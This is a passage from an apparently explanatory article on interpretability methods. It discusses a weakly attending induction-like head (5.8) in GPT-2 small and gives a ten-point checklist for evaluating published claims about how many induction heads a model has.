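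GPT-2 small contains a head that resembles Y. On the sentences in *Interpretability in the Wild*, head 5.8 attends most to the start token and next most to the induction target, but its attention weight on the target is below 0.1. The paper still includes it in the circuit. In a version of the circuit without two heads that oppose the correct answer, removing 5.8 reduced the preference for the right name from 4.07 to 3.83 logits, or about 6%. The researchers chose that version to bring out the head's contribution, so 6% is probably not a typical effect. Still, the result shows that a small weight on the target is not enough reason to dismiss a head.

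If blocking the target in Y has no measurable effect, the head's matching is real but unimportant on these batches. It could still matter on other text, such as code.

### A checklist for published head counts

Readers can use the list below to judge a claim such as "this model has 31 induction heads". The first three items are essential because without them the count could include heads like X and Z. Items 8 and 9 matter most when a study claims that the heads produce one of the model's abilities.

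1. The study gives the target position as a formula, and its authors have tested the code on artificial attention patterns.
2. The period varies between sequences, and the study states its range.
3. A control batch without repetition uses the same index pairs, and the study reports both averages as well as their difference.
4. The study reports the sink mass and gives scores with and without BOS.
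5. The study explains how it combines several targets, what score an ideal head would get, and how it chose the threshold. If it selects a fixed number of top heads, it doesn't present that number as a finding.
6. The researchers select heads on one batch and score them on another, with intervals based on whole sequences. Maitra and colleagues show how much this can matter for a probe that predicts the next token from a model's internal activity. Its accuracy was 0.0398 on the data used to fit it but 0.0086 on new data, where chance was 0.0078.
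7. The study names the type of text and its length. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) finds that the classic induction pattern receives less than 2% of attention on prose in Mistral-7B, after excluding sinks. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) also finds that scores from ordinary text understate induction heads, because repeats that trigger them are rare there.
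8. A copying test shows what the heads write.
9. An ablation uses sequences with varied periods and compares the result with several random sets from the same layers, leaving out all candidate induction heads.
10. The study lists every selected head with its layer, number and scores, so that other researchers can check whether they find the same heads.
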